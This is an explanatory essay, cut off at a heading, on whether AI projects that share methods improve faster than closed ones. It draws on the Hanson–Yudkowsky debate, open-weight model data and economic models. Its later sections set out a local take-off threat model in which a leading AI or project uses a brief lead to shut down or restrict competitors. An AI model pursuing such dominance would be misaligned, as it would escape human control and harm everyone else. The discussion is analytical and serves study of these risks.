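# Shared or isolated AI development: which improves faster, and when

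## What it means for an AI project to share or to stay isolated

An artificial intelligence (AI) project that finds a better way to train its models can share the method by publishing it, so that other projects can build on it, or stay isolated by keeping the method to itself. Some people expect AI to advance fastest when many projects build on one another's improvements, while others expect a single closed project to pull ahead by keeping its improvements to itself.

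Laboratories face this choice regularly and do not all decide the same way. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a technique called Attention Residuals, which changes how the layers of a neural network use the results of earlier layers. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a model with the technique matched a standard one with 20 per cent less computing power in training. By April 2025 Google DeepMind had instead put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers so that competitors would not benefit from them, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

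### Field speed and project lead

People who argue about whether an AI project should share its work often confuse how fast the whole field moves with how far a single project leads. One can measure that lead by how many months a rival takes to match what the project can do now.

A simple calculation shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose ten laboratories have equal computing power and one of them finds a method that does the same work with 20 per cent less computing. Its hardware can now do 1.25 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.8). If it keeps the method to itself, the ten together have the equivalent of 10.25 laboratories' computing power, a gain of 2.5 per cent, and the inventor has a 25 per cent advantage over each rival. If it publishes the method and everyone adopts it, the ten have the equivalent of 12.5, and the inventor loses its advantage. The calculation omits whether anyone would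 have paid for the research without the prospect of keeping the result, whether the method works equally well in other laboratories' systems, and what those laboratories would add to it and publish in turn. Much of the disagreement about sharing is about the size of these effects.

In 2017 Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, a design for neural networks. The Transformer is the "T" in ChatGPT, as Axios notes in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), and ChatGPT is the product of a rival, OpenAI. The whole field could build on the design, and Google ended up chasing a competitor that had done so. In 2023 Google told its researchers that they could release AI papers only after the company had used the findings in its products. Fox Business, in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats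 up*, traced the change partly to concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai warned that the rules would stifle AI innovation, while the newspaper's sources inside DeepMind said the aim was to protect the company's edge (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Both statements can be true, because a publication rule can slow the field and lengthen one company's lead at the same time.

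The number of laboratories that share also matters. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a general rule that pushes every developer towards openness from one laboratory's decision to be more open than its commercial interest would suggest. A general rule might reduce research spending because it changes what all developers can expect to earn from an invention, whereas one laboratory's decision mostly leaves the others' incentives unchanged. Bostrom thought that such a decision would plausibly speed progress, but he could not determine whether a general rule would speed or slow it.

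### What a laboratory can share

Bostrom describes openness as a set of separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. A laboratory can publish late instead of never, or release one of a model's five most important ingredients and hold back the rest.

| What a laboratory shares | What a recipient can do with it | What the recipient must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and papers | Try the method in its own system | Working code, data, computing power, and the skill to make the method work |
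| Code | Run the method without rewriting it, and see exactly what the laboratory did | Data and computing power |
| Data | Train its own models on the data and examine what went into the original | A training method and computing power |
| Trained weights | Run the finished model, adapt it, compress it, pass it on | Hardware, and its own recipe for any successor |
| A model's outputs | Use the answers, or train another model on them | A model to train, and usually the owner's permission |

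Readers can check a mathematical proof from the paper alone, but they may need the code and data to check an experiment. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of papers at the five leading AI conferences in 2024 were empirical.

Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model responds. A recipient can fine-tune them, or continue training them on a narrower set of examples. According to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, the less demanding techniques take hours on one high-end chip. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found a growing group of developers who take large released models, fine-tune them or compress them for cheaper hardware, and release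 the results.

Outputs are the hardest ingredient for a laboratory to withhold, because a company that sells access to a model is selling its outputs. A competitor can collect outputs from this "teacher" model and use them to train a "student", a technique called distillation. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones without objection. The dispute is over competitors who use the technique to build a similar system at much lower cost, as iPress explains in *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report. The legal position is uncertain, and developers who object tend to allege a breach of their terms of service rather than copyright infringement, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese account of work by the analyst firm RedMonk.

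### Open-weight and fully open-source models

An "open" AI model may be open-weight or fully open-source. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but usually not the training data or details of the training method. A fully open-source model comes with the materials needed to recreate it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI to include the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but must say what the data was and where it came from. The OLMo models from the research institute AI2 come with weights, training data and training code.

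Not everyone accepts this definition. Meta called its Llama models open source without releasing their training data or training code. It told TIME that there is no single definition of open-source AI (*The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*, 2024). Governments differ as well. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that Singapore's framework expects an open-source developer to provide everything needed to retrain the model from scratch, whereas companies commonly call a model open source if its weights can be downloaded under a lenient licence.

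Whether a developer shares only a model's weights or also its data and training methods affects how fast others can make progress. Someone with the weights can improve the existing model. To train a better one from scratch, they need to know how the first developer chose and cleaned the data and ran the training, and the weights reveal little of that. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that published data and training pipelines make it easier for a country to train its own model. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that without them, the first developer's design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

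### Why methods copy freely and computing power does not

Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. Bostrom counts software and knowledge about algorithms as non-rival. If a hundred laboratories adopt Attention Residuals, Moonshot's copy works as well as before, but Moonshot loses the advantage of being the only one to have it.

Computing power is a rival good, because a chip busy with one laboratory's training run cannot do another's at the same time. The supply is also tight at its source, because almost all of the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anyone may copy the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a download of about 1.56 terabytes, but the configuration that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists for running the model needs 64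 or more specialised chips. Mozilla describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who have it, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Sharing therefore evens out projects' methods but not their hardware. If one laboratory has ten times as many chips as another and both adopt a published method that needs 20 per cent less computation, the first still has a ten-to-one advantage. Algorithms are non-rival and easy to copy once released, but their owners can keep them secret. Even after publication, rivals need time and effort to get an algorithm working. Bostrom notes that this delay can briefly give the originator an effective monopoly, even without secrecy.

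### Full isolation and one-way secrecy

A project in full isolation neither shares its improvements with other projects nor uses theirs. A project that practises one-way secrecy uses what others publish but keeps its own improvements private. People who call a laboratory "closed" usually mean one-way secrecy, and most closed laboratories do practise it. Reading a rival's paper takes little effort and gives nothing away, so a laboratory that wants to protect its lead has no reason to stop. It would lose little by ignoring outside work only if its own system had become so unusual that other people's methods no longer fitted.

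Full isolation is also hard to achieve, because people change jobs and take what they know with them. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zeki that Nolan reports. A fully isolated laboratory would have to avoid hiring from its rivals and keep its own staff from leaving for them.

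One-way secrecy depends on other laboratories publishing. A laboratory that is alone in practising it has the whole field's improvements plus its own. If every laboratory adopts it, they can learn from each other only through leaks, and each is close to full isolation even if it doesn't want to be.

Economists call such a leak a spillover, meaning a benefit from one project's research that reaches others who did not fund it. When one shop on a street opens on Sundays and does well, its neighbours learn from the result without running the trial themselves. Publication is the largest channel for spillovers in AI, but they also occur when staff leave for other projects, or when a project merely hears that a rival has got something to work.

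Users can also give a project an advantage. Through a network effect, a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a messaging app does when one's friends join, even if the software itself doesn't improve. Learning from use means improving a system with the data, reports and corrections that its users generate, as when a navigation app updates its map after drivers report closed roads. Learning from use may favour closed AI services, whose owners can see how people use them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could train their models continuously on user feedback. A developer that releases weights does not see what happens on other people's machines unless the users report back.

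### The position in late 2026

The strongest AI models are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, put the average lag at four months in May 2026. Some of the strongest closed models are not generally available at first. In October 2026 Google gave only selected cybersecurity workers access to Gemini 4 Argon, pending further safety tests. Xataka, in *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), observes that restricting access also protects a competitive advantage.

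Some companies switch between open and closed development, and some do both at once. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, but from GPT-3 onwards it kept its weights and training procedures secret, as did much of the industry, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). It later released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, alongside its closed ones. Google also offers both, with Gemma as its open-weight family. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights or a paper on its design.

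Open and closed developers both keep their training recipes mostly private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, but Meta's score halved and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30 even though they publish model weights.

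Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 individual model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Fully open-source releases met 16.07 criteria on average and open-weight releases met 5.19. Part of that difference arises because the researchers used access to code and data to help sort the models into these groups. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met the criterion for stating how much data went into the model, five met the one for explaining how the developer acquired it, and none met the one for access to the training code.

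## The case that projects which share will outpace loners

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the case for sharing in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected a local take-off, in which one project's AI improves so fast, over weeks or even hours, that it leaves all others behind. Hanson accepted that AI as a whole might advance very quickly but doubted that one project could advance that fast alone.

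Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve tools that help make one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build ever better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Yet its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

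Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's story is evidence that a team can have the big ideas years before anyone else and still not dominate the field. It is only weak evidence about secrecy, because he demonstrated his work in public.

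### From many designs to common standards

In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson based his argument on how technologies usually develop. A new technology first appears in many styles, most of which later seem odd, as steam-powered cars and mail by pneumatic tube do now. As people build and use the different versions, they learn which work better. Network effects and economies of scale then lock in the popular designs. Once most cars burn petrol, for example, filling stations, mechanics and parts makers all serve petrol cars, and a company that still makes steam cars has to provide its own parts and services, while its competitors can buy theirs.

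Once a design is accepted, competitors work on small variations of it. Because their products have so much in common, an improvement to one is often useful in another, so the group's improvements accumulate. A project with an unusual standard cannot use most of that work, and a project that starts from scratch must first reproduce it. Hanson concluded that such loners rarely beat established groups.

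Hanson was answering an objection from Yudkowsky, who had pointed out that AI projects of the time had almost nothing to trade. Their designs differed so much that no project could buy a standard store of knowledge and plug it into its own system. Hanson took this as a sign of immaturity. He argued that visionaries and academics pursue incompatible approaches because they care more about writing papers than about making real systems, while commercial software developers try much harder to match standards. He expected AI projects to become more compatible as AI became a business.

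Hanson had made a broader version of the point in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", which he excerpted during the debate. He wrote that people who imagine the future tend to picture self-sufficient units, such as a space colony that makes everything it needs or a small group whose technology advances independently of everyone else's. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but so do small groups that trade with the rest of the world, and Hanson thought the trading groups remained far ahead.

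### Content and architecture

The next day, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson traced the disagreement to two parts of an AI system: its "content", the small modular features that developers can add or replace one at a time, and its "architecture", the most important and least modular features, which developers cannot change without disturbing much of the rest. In a city, a shop would count as content and the street plan as architecture. Hanson compared minds to cities in 2010, writing that cities work well mostly because people have got many details right, and that minds probably improve in the same gradual way.

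He used "content" to mean both facts, such as the capital of France, and anything within an architecture that helps a system direct its attention well. He argued that a human baby has a good architecture and plenty of raw data, but it also inherits expectations about which patterns matter, and its parents then tell it a great deal. An AI system would likewise need some way to inherit much of what people already know.

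If progress consists mostly of content, each improvement is small and no project finds more than a fraction of them. Suppose a hundred equal projects each find 14 improvements, each improvement makes a system 1 per cent better, and all of them work in every system. A project with all 1,400 ends up more than a million times better than it began (1.01^1,400), while a project in full isolation has only its own 14 and ends up 15 per cent better. A project that practises one-way secrecy uses the 1,386 that the others publish, hides its own 14, and ends up 15 per cent ahead of everyone else.

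Architectural progress would allow much larger leads. If the same millionfold gain came from twenty insights that each doubled a system's power, a project that found five of them and kept them secret would be 32 times as powerful as its rivals. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against full isolation. It gives a project little reason to publish its own work, although it implies that a secretive project's lead will stay small.

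Hanson also expected leaks to shrink such leads. His earlier post, "Friendliness Factors", lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Leaks narrow the gap because competitors copy the leader, and shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Suppliers also gain when the firms they supply do well. The spread of farming and industry left competitors less unequal than earlier transitions had, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more easily.

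### Twenty insights that each double a system's power

Hanson then asked what a local take-off would require. He imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubles the system's effectiveness and so gives the project just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they would make the system 2^20, or 1,048,576, times as effective. Hanson thought this would still be "nowhere near enough".

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a project starts out too small for anyone to notice and ends up stronger than the rest of the world. He did not say how large a gain this would take. If the project began with a billionth of the world's capacity for innovation, a millionfold gain would bring it to a thousandth, but ten more doublings would bring it level. The exact number of insights therefore matters less than whether one project could find them in quick succession, with each making the next possible.

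Hanson saw no sign in AI research of a dense run of powerful architectural insights, and he asked what evidence there was for one. He saw endless variations on a few recycled architectural ideas. He also thought too much effort went into the architecture of systems that had too little content, which academics had little incentive to produce. This was an informed impression, not a measurement. He distrusted models in which two things speed each other up without limit, because in a real economy dozens of factors influence one another, many with diminishing returns, and the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate.

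### The role of Cyc

Hanson's main example of accumulated content was Cyc, a large store of common-sense facts that people enter by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. He thought people would have to supply it until a system had enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described content as the bottleneck in AI, and Cyc as a shared resource that many programs could use.

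Hanson saw Cyc as an alternative to the habit of starting every AI project from nothing. He predicted that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's store of knowledge and translate it into their own formats. The language models that came later learned from text instead.

Yudkowsky replied that most of what Cyc contained was not knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a random string and seeing what the system could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc might only be able to count and check some simple logic. Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of the knowledge needed for conversation.

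Hanson's case does not depend on Cyc. He wrote that Cyc's content might or might not start a community of AI projects that share, but that AI would not arrive without a great deal of content from somewhere. Cyc was also an awkward model for sharing. Hanson noted that critics had faulted the project for working privately instead of publishing everything, and the public version, OpenCyc, included only part of Cyc's content.

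### Hanson's later reasons

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated human brains. He listed 15 reasons to doubt that one small team could overtake the world, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson wrote that people who expect this must believe in a very powerful set of architectural innovations that one team could find first and keep secret for long enough.

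Several of his reasons concern AI research itself. He wrote that in sixty years, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to how well systems performed, that new architectures were becoming rarer, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He also argued more generally that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that most economic progress does not come from basic research.

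The argument most directly about sharing comes from human evolution. People who expect a local take-off often cite humans overtaking other primates as evidence that a better brain design can make a huge difference. Hanson replied that human brains seem to differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that this take-off came mainly from sharing culture. A small change in the brain could have carried humans past a threshold at which they began to accumulate what others had learned.

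Hanson explains each reason only briefly. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. The claims about architecture also date from the year before Google published the Transformer.

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson described the issue as one of "lumpiness", or how far progress comes in a few large jumps. He said that research on innovation finds mostly small steps with an occasional big one, and that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works. For example, the performance of the best locomotive in service has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. Hanson conceded that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was a lump, but he thought it no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

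Hanson also pointed to how citations are distributed across academic papers. The most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is much the same in every field. Because the pattern varies so little between fields, it cannot show whether AI depends on big insights more than others do. Hanson said his view could change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between human and primate brains.

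### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, while US officials were debating whether to restrict open-weight models, a group of technology companies published an open letter opposing such restrictions. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Later counts are higher, at least partly because more organisations kept signing. Krikorian's *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) gave 35, and Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* gave nearly 150. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the page that hosts the full list, gave more than 270 on 3 August. That list includes Google, OpenAI and Amazon but not Anthropic.

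Only part of the letter is about speed. The signatories recall that open-source programmers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. They write that those programmers created a shared foundation on which generations of engineers built. They argue that open weights now let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that the resulting competition among developers, chip makers and cloud companies spurs innovation. The first of these arguments resembles Hanson's account of a community that accumulates its members' work. The signatories do not estimate how much open weights speed up AI's improvement.

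Their main concern is how widely AI spreads. They write that people will judge American leadership "not by one frontier AI model" but by whether an open ecosystem reaches every sector. A country could put AI into every factory and hospital without improving the best model.

The claims about market power are that open weights keep customers from depending on a single supplier and prevent a few companies from taking most of the gains. On safety, the signatories argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a closed company would miss. Shivam writes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Anthropic disputed that openness inherently favours defenders. None of these claims settles whether sharing makes AI improve faster, since open weights could make customers more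 independent while slowing research, or speed up research while making attacks easier.

Many signatories also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shepard (2026) observed that wider use of open-weight models would increase sales of chips from firms such as Nvidia. Signing the letter also does not commit a company to sharing. Google and OpenAI backed it while keeping their strongest models closed, and neither joined the alliance that Nvidia formed three days later to develop and share security tools, as Shivam reported.

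### Mozilla's argument

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a person would need. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. It also estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in roughly eleven months. Mozilla does not predict this, and notes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

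Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, points to a similar rise in overall scores. The best open models scored 54 in spring 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, while the best closed model scored 60, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). The gap has not narrowed steadily, however. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla figures in which closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Their lead then grew to 3.3 points.

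These figures show that open models have improved quickly, but not that sharing is the reason. A follower can aim at results that a leader has already achieved, and can distil the leader's models, a technique that the letter's signatories defend as normal. Some of the improvement in open models may therefore come from work that closed laboratories paid for. Open developers also keep parts of their recipes from one another. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included its full data recipe.

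Krikorian's own case for openness is mostly about power. He writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4 per cent of the revenue. He expects the contest to move to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. A company that controls the harness can make it expensive for customers to leave, even if they could easily replace the model inside. He compares the present with the early internet, when developers chose the open standards HTML and HTTP over closed services such as AOL. This resembles the mechanism Hanson describes, since a popular standard drew in work from many developers, but Krikorian uses the example to argue about who will control AI, not how fast it will improve.

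### What the case assumes

Hanson explicitly assumed a large community of AI developers with real customers, in which most developers follow common architectural standards and share content. He also assumed that AI systems improve mostly by gaining more and better content, that the rate of gain depends mostly on the content they already have, and that architecture has only a minor influence. If a few architectural insights matter more than all the content, a project that finds them first could pull far ahead of a large community.

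The case also depends on improvements working outside the system where they were developed. In the example of the hundred projects, every improvement worked everywhere. If only one in a hundred did, a member of the sharing group would have its own 14 improvements and about 14 usable ones from the other projects, making it about 32 per cent better than at the start instead of a million times better. The loner, at 15 per cent better, would no longer look hopelessly behind, especially if working alone let it improve its own system faster.

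The case also depends on developers continuing to contribute. Each is tempted to use what others share while keeping its own work secret, but if most do this, little shared work will accumulate. Hanson expected commercial pressure to push developers towards common standards, but it may also push them to keep what they build on those standards secret.

Finally, the argument holds only if the sharing projects together find more improvements than the loner does. Hanson's loners are small teams competing with a whole industry. A closed company with more researchers and computing power than all the sharing projects combined could find more improvements and would lose little by ignoring theirs.

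## The case that one closed project can pull ahead

Hanson's argument assumes that projects can use one another's improvements, which Yudkowsky doubted. In a comment on one of Yudkowsky's November 2008 posts, Hanson asked why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to the others, and called this the key point that Yudkowsky had yet to argue clearly. Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer of the debate on 3 December in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", which is in their collection.

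### Why improvements might not travel

Yudkowsky's first argument was that AIs cannot easily share what they have learned. If two AIs running the same code each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it. Because they learned separately, their internal symbols do not match, and neither can simply copy the other's thoughts. They could build a common language by looking at the same apple together and working out which of their concepts correspond, but that would take a fair amount of work even for identical programs, and far more for AIs with different designs.

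A programmer in 2008 therefore found it easier to give a new system raw examples and let it redo the learning. Yudkowsky expected this practice to become more common as computing got cheaper, because relearning would get cheaper too. He also thought sharing would get harder before it got easier as AI grew more sophisticated, and he was not sure AI would get over this "hump" before a take-off began.

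Yudkowsky then applied the same reasoning to code. An AI that finds a better way to search its own memory can install the change at once, but the change may not work in an AI that is built differently. He allowed that abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm for a task that many AIs perform, would transfer more easily and might be well worth selling. But he argued that few algorithms had ever come into general use, and that an AI able to rebuild such an insight in its own terms would already be able to do AI theory. For trade in code to keep projects level, many AIs would have to reach that stage before any one of them took off.

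A project that keeps its improvements to itself also keeps the compound growth that comes from them. If two projects start level and use each improvement to help find the next, but one improves by 1 per cent a week and the other by 2 per cent, the faster project will be nearly three times as good as the slower one after two years and thirteen times as good after five. The slower project would not fall so far behind if it could copy the faster one's improvements.

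Yudkowsky was describing AIs that trade with each other, and he said little about human engineers, who can read about a method and rebuild it in another system. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the two men's predictions, scores this point for Hanson mainly for that reason. People, rather than the AIs themselves, routinely transfer what one neural network has learned to another, and most projects now use similar networks. How far improvements carry over is a separate question, but the incompatibility Yudkowsky saw in 2008 has shrunk a great deal.

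### Countries and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he began with a puzzle about economic growth. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows most should keep pulling further ahead. He answered that this does not happen, because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced.

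As the human line evolved better brains, chimpanzees fell further behind because the genes responsible did not spread to them. Better brains may also have increased the evolutionary pressure for still better ones. Yudkowsky argued that, even with this feedback, humans would not have pulled far ahead if their genetic improvements had kept spreading to other primates.

Hanson agreed about the species barrier. In a post of 4 December 2008, he wrote that he expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide, unless the new barriers to sharing information resembled the one between humans and chimpanzees more than those that farmers and early industrialists faced. The two men disagreed about which of these precedents AI would follow.

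Humans and chimpanzees are separated by their ability to understand ideas as well as by their genes. In "Surprised by Brains", a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for the debate, one speaker remarks that a chimpanzee could not give enough in return to justify the effort of explaining an idea to it. Openness does not help a recipient who cannot use what is shared. Today's AI laboratories are much more like China and Australia, since their engineers can understand each other's papers. But a small laboratory that cannot afford the chips to apply a published method is in a milder version of the chimpanzee's position.

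### Conditions for a local and a distributed take-off

Yudkowsky described two extreme cases using *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is above one, the reaction sustains itself. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

| Condition | Local take-off | Distributed take-off |
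|---|---|---|
| Designs | So varied that relearning from data is cheaper than trading what AIs have learned | Similar enough for AIs to trade knowledge, code and algorithms freely |
| Secrecy | Leading projects keep most of their research to themselves | Projects keep few innovations secret, because selling them pays better |
| Number of projects | A few leaders | Very many |
| Source of improvement | The AI's own changes, after a basic advance that no other project has | Mostly other AIs and published research |
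| Growth in size | One AI can spread over more and more hardware and still pursue a single set of goals | A large AI has to split into parts with their own goals |
| Position of laggards | A late surge in the leader's ability turns a short lead into a huge one | Laggards catch up on cheap knowledge, and leaders do not absorb or eliminate them |
| Outcome | One AI can shut down or restrict its competitors | Much trade and no global coordination |

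Real cases could combine features from different columns, as Yudkowsky pointed out. The present one does, because a few companies lead and keep their recipes mostly private while their systems have much in common. "Distributed" refers only to the AIs. Yudkowsky expected a distributed take-off to leave humans behind too, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

In the local case, Yudkowsky imagined a competitor only seven days behind. Suppose both projects follow the same path. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1 per cent more capable than its rival, but if ability doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. A project that far ahead might use the week to stop its rival from ever catching up.

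*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives the two kinds of take-off a mathematical form. Its "reproduction number" compares how much each gain in AI's research ability speeds up later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one, and fade if it is below one. Burtsev then extends this to projects whose gains also help one another. If the projects are identical, the group's number is one project's effect on itself plus the effects it receives from all the others.

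Suppose each of three projects has an effect of 0.7 on itself and receives 0.2 from each of the other two. Each project's number is 0.7 alone, which is below the threshold, but together they reach 1.1. If one project then practises one-way secrecy, receiving everything the others find but sharing nothing, the other two have only each other's help. Their number drops to 0.9 and the secretive project's own number is still 0.7, so gains fade everywhere, even at the secretive project. In a larger field, one such project matters less. With ten projects that each have an effect of 0.7 on themselves and 0.05 on each of the others, one project's secrecy lowers the group's number only from 1.15 to 1.10.

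A local take-off requires a project whose effect on itself exceeds one. In Burtsev's closed scenario, three laboratories exchange little, and the leader's effect on itself starts at exactly one. In his open scenario, every project starts below one and puts in 20 per cent less research effort, but the projects exchange a lot. The open group reaches broadly human-level AI after 9.75 years, and the closed laboratories reach it after 10.40. Far more capable AI takes the open group 12.58 years and the closed laboratories 16.53. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured their real values. A closed leader that started well above one could do much better.

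### Using a discovery instead of selling it

In a distributed take-off, inventors sell what they find. Yudkowsky compared them to the novelist Stephen King, who gets far more from selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than from keeping it to himself. Most inventions are also more profitable to sell than to keep, because inventors can use only a little of their value themselves.

If a discovery makes its owner much better at finding further discoveries, the finder has little reason to sell it to someone who would compete for the same prize. Suppose sole possession is worth 100 to the finder, and a sale would give the buyer an even chance of taking that 100 instead. The buyer will pay at most 50, which is what the finder loses, so neither gains from the deal. If competing uses up part of the prize, the sale leaves the two worse off overall. Selling makes sense when the users do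 not compete for the same prize. For example, if ten buyers could each earn 100 from the discovery in separate markets, the finder could collect up to 1,000 and still use it at home.

Yudkowsky gave an example, which he did not himself find plausible, of a project that gains more by keeping a discovery secret than by selling it. A simple trick gives its finder superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, within five seconds. After one second, another project might offer a billion dollars for the trick. The finder would still do better to keep it secret for four more seconds, because it could then take a share of the universe worth far more than a billion dollars.

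The same example shows why large enough returns would make most of the other conditions in the table irrelevant. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds. The number of projects, the similarity of their designs and how freely they usually publish can't help a rival in so short a time. Yudkowsky allowed one possible exception, that large minds might inevitably split into quarrelling parts.

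With less extreme returns, the outcome depends on whether the finder can exploit a discovery before others copy it or find it themselves. If exploiting it takes two years and copying it takes six months, others will have it long before the finder is done. A project that needs years must also pay for its chips in the meantime, usually by selling something.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. In 12 interviews, researchers said that releasing such a model could speed up competitors, and in 10 they said that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. One thought that $100,000 of computing might replace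 $1 million in AI researchers' salaries.

Financial pressure to release the models also came up in 10 interviews. A start-up founder said that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want growing revenue. The sample is small and partly self-selected, since only some of the 182 people invited took part, but the interviews help explain why the researchers disagreed. Those who expected secrecy stressed a strong model's value to its owner, while those who expected release stressed the cost of withholding it.

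A company can also use a model itself before selling it. *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* predicts that the leading laboratories will offer their best models to outside developers only after a delay, partly to prevent distillation and partly to save scarce computing power for more profitable uses.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

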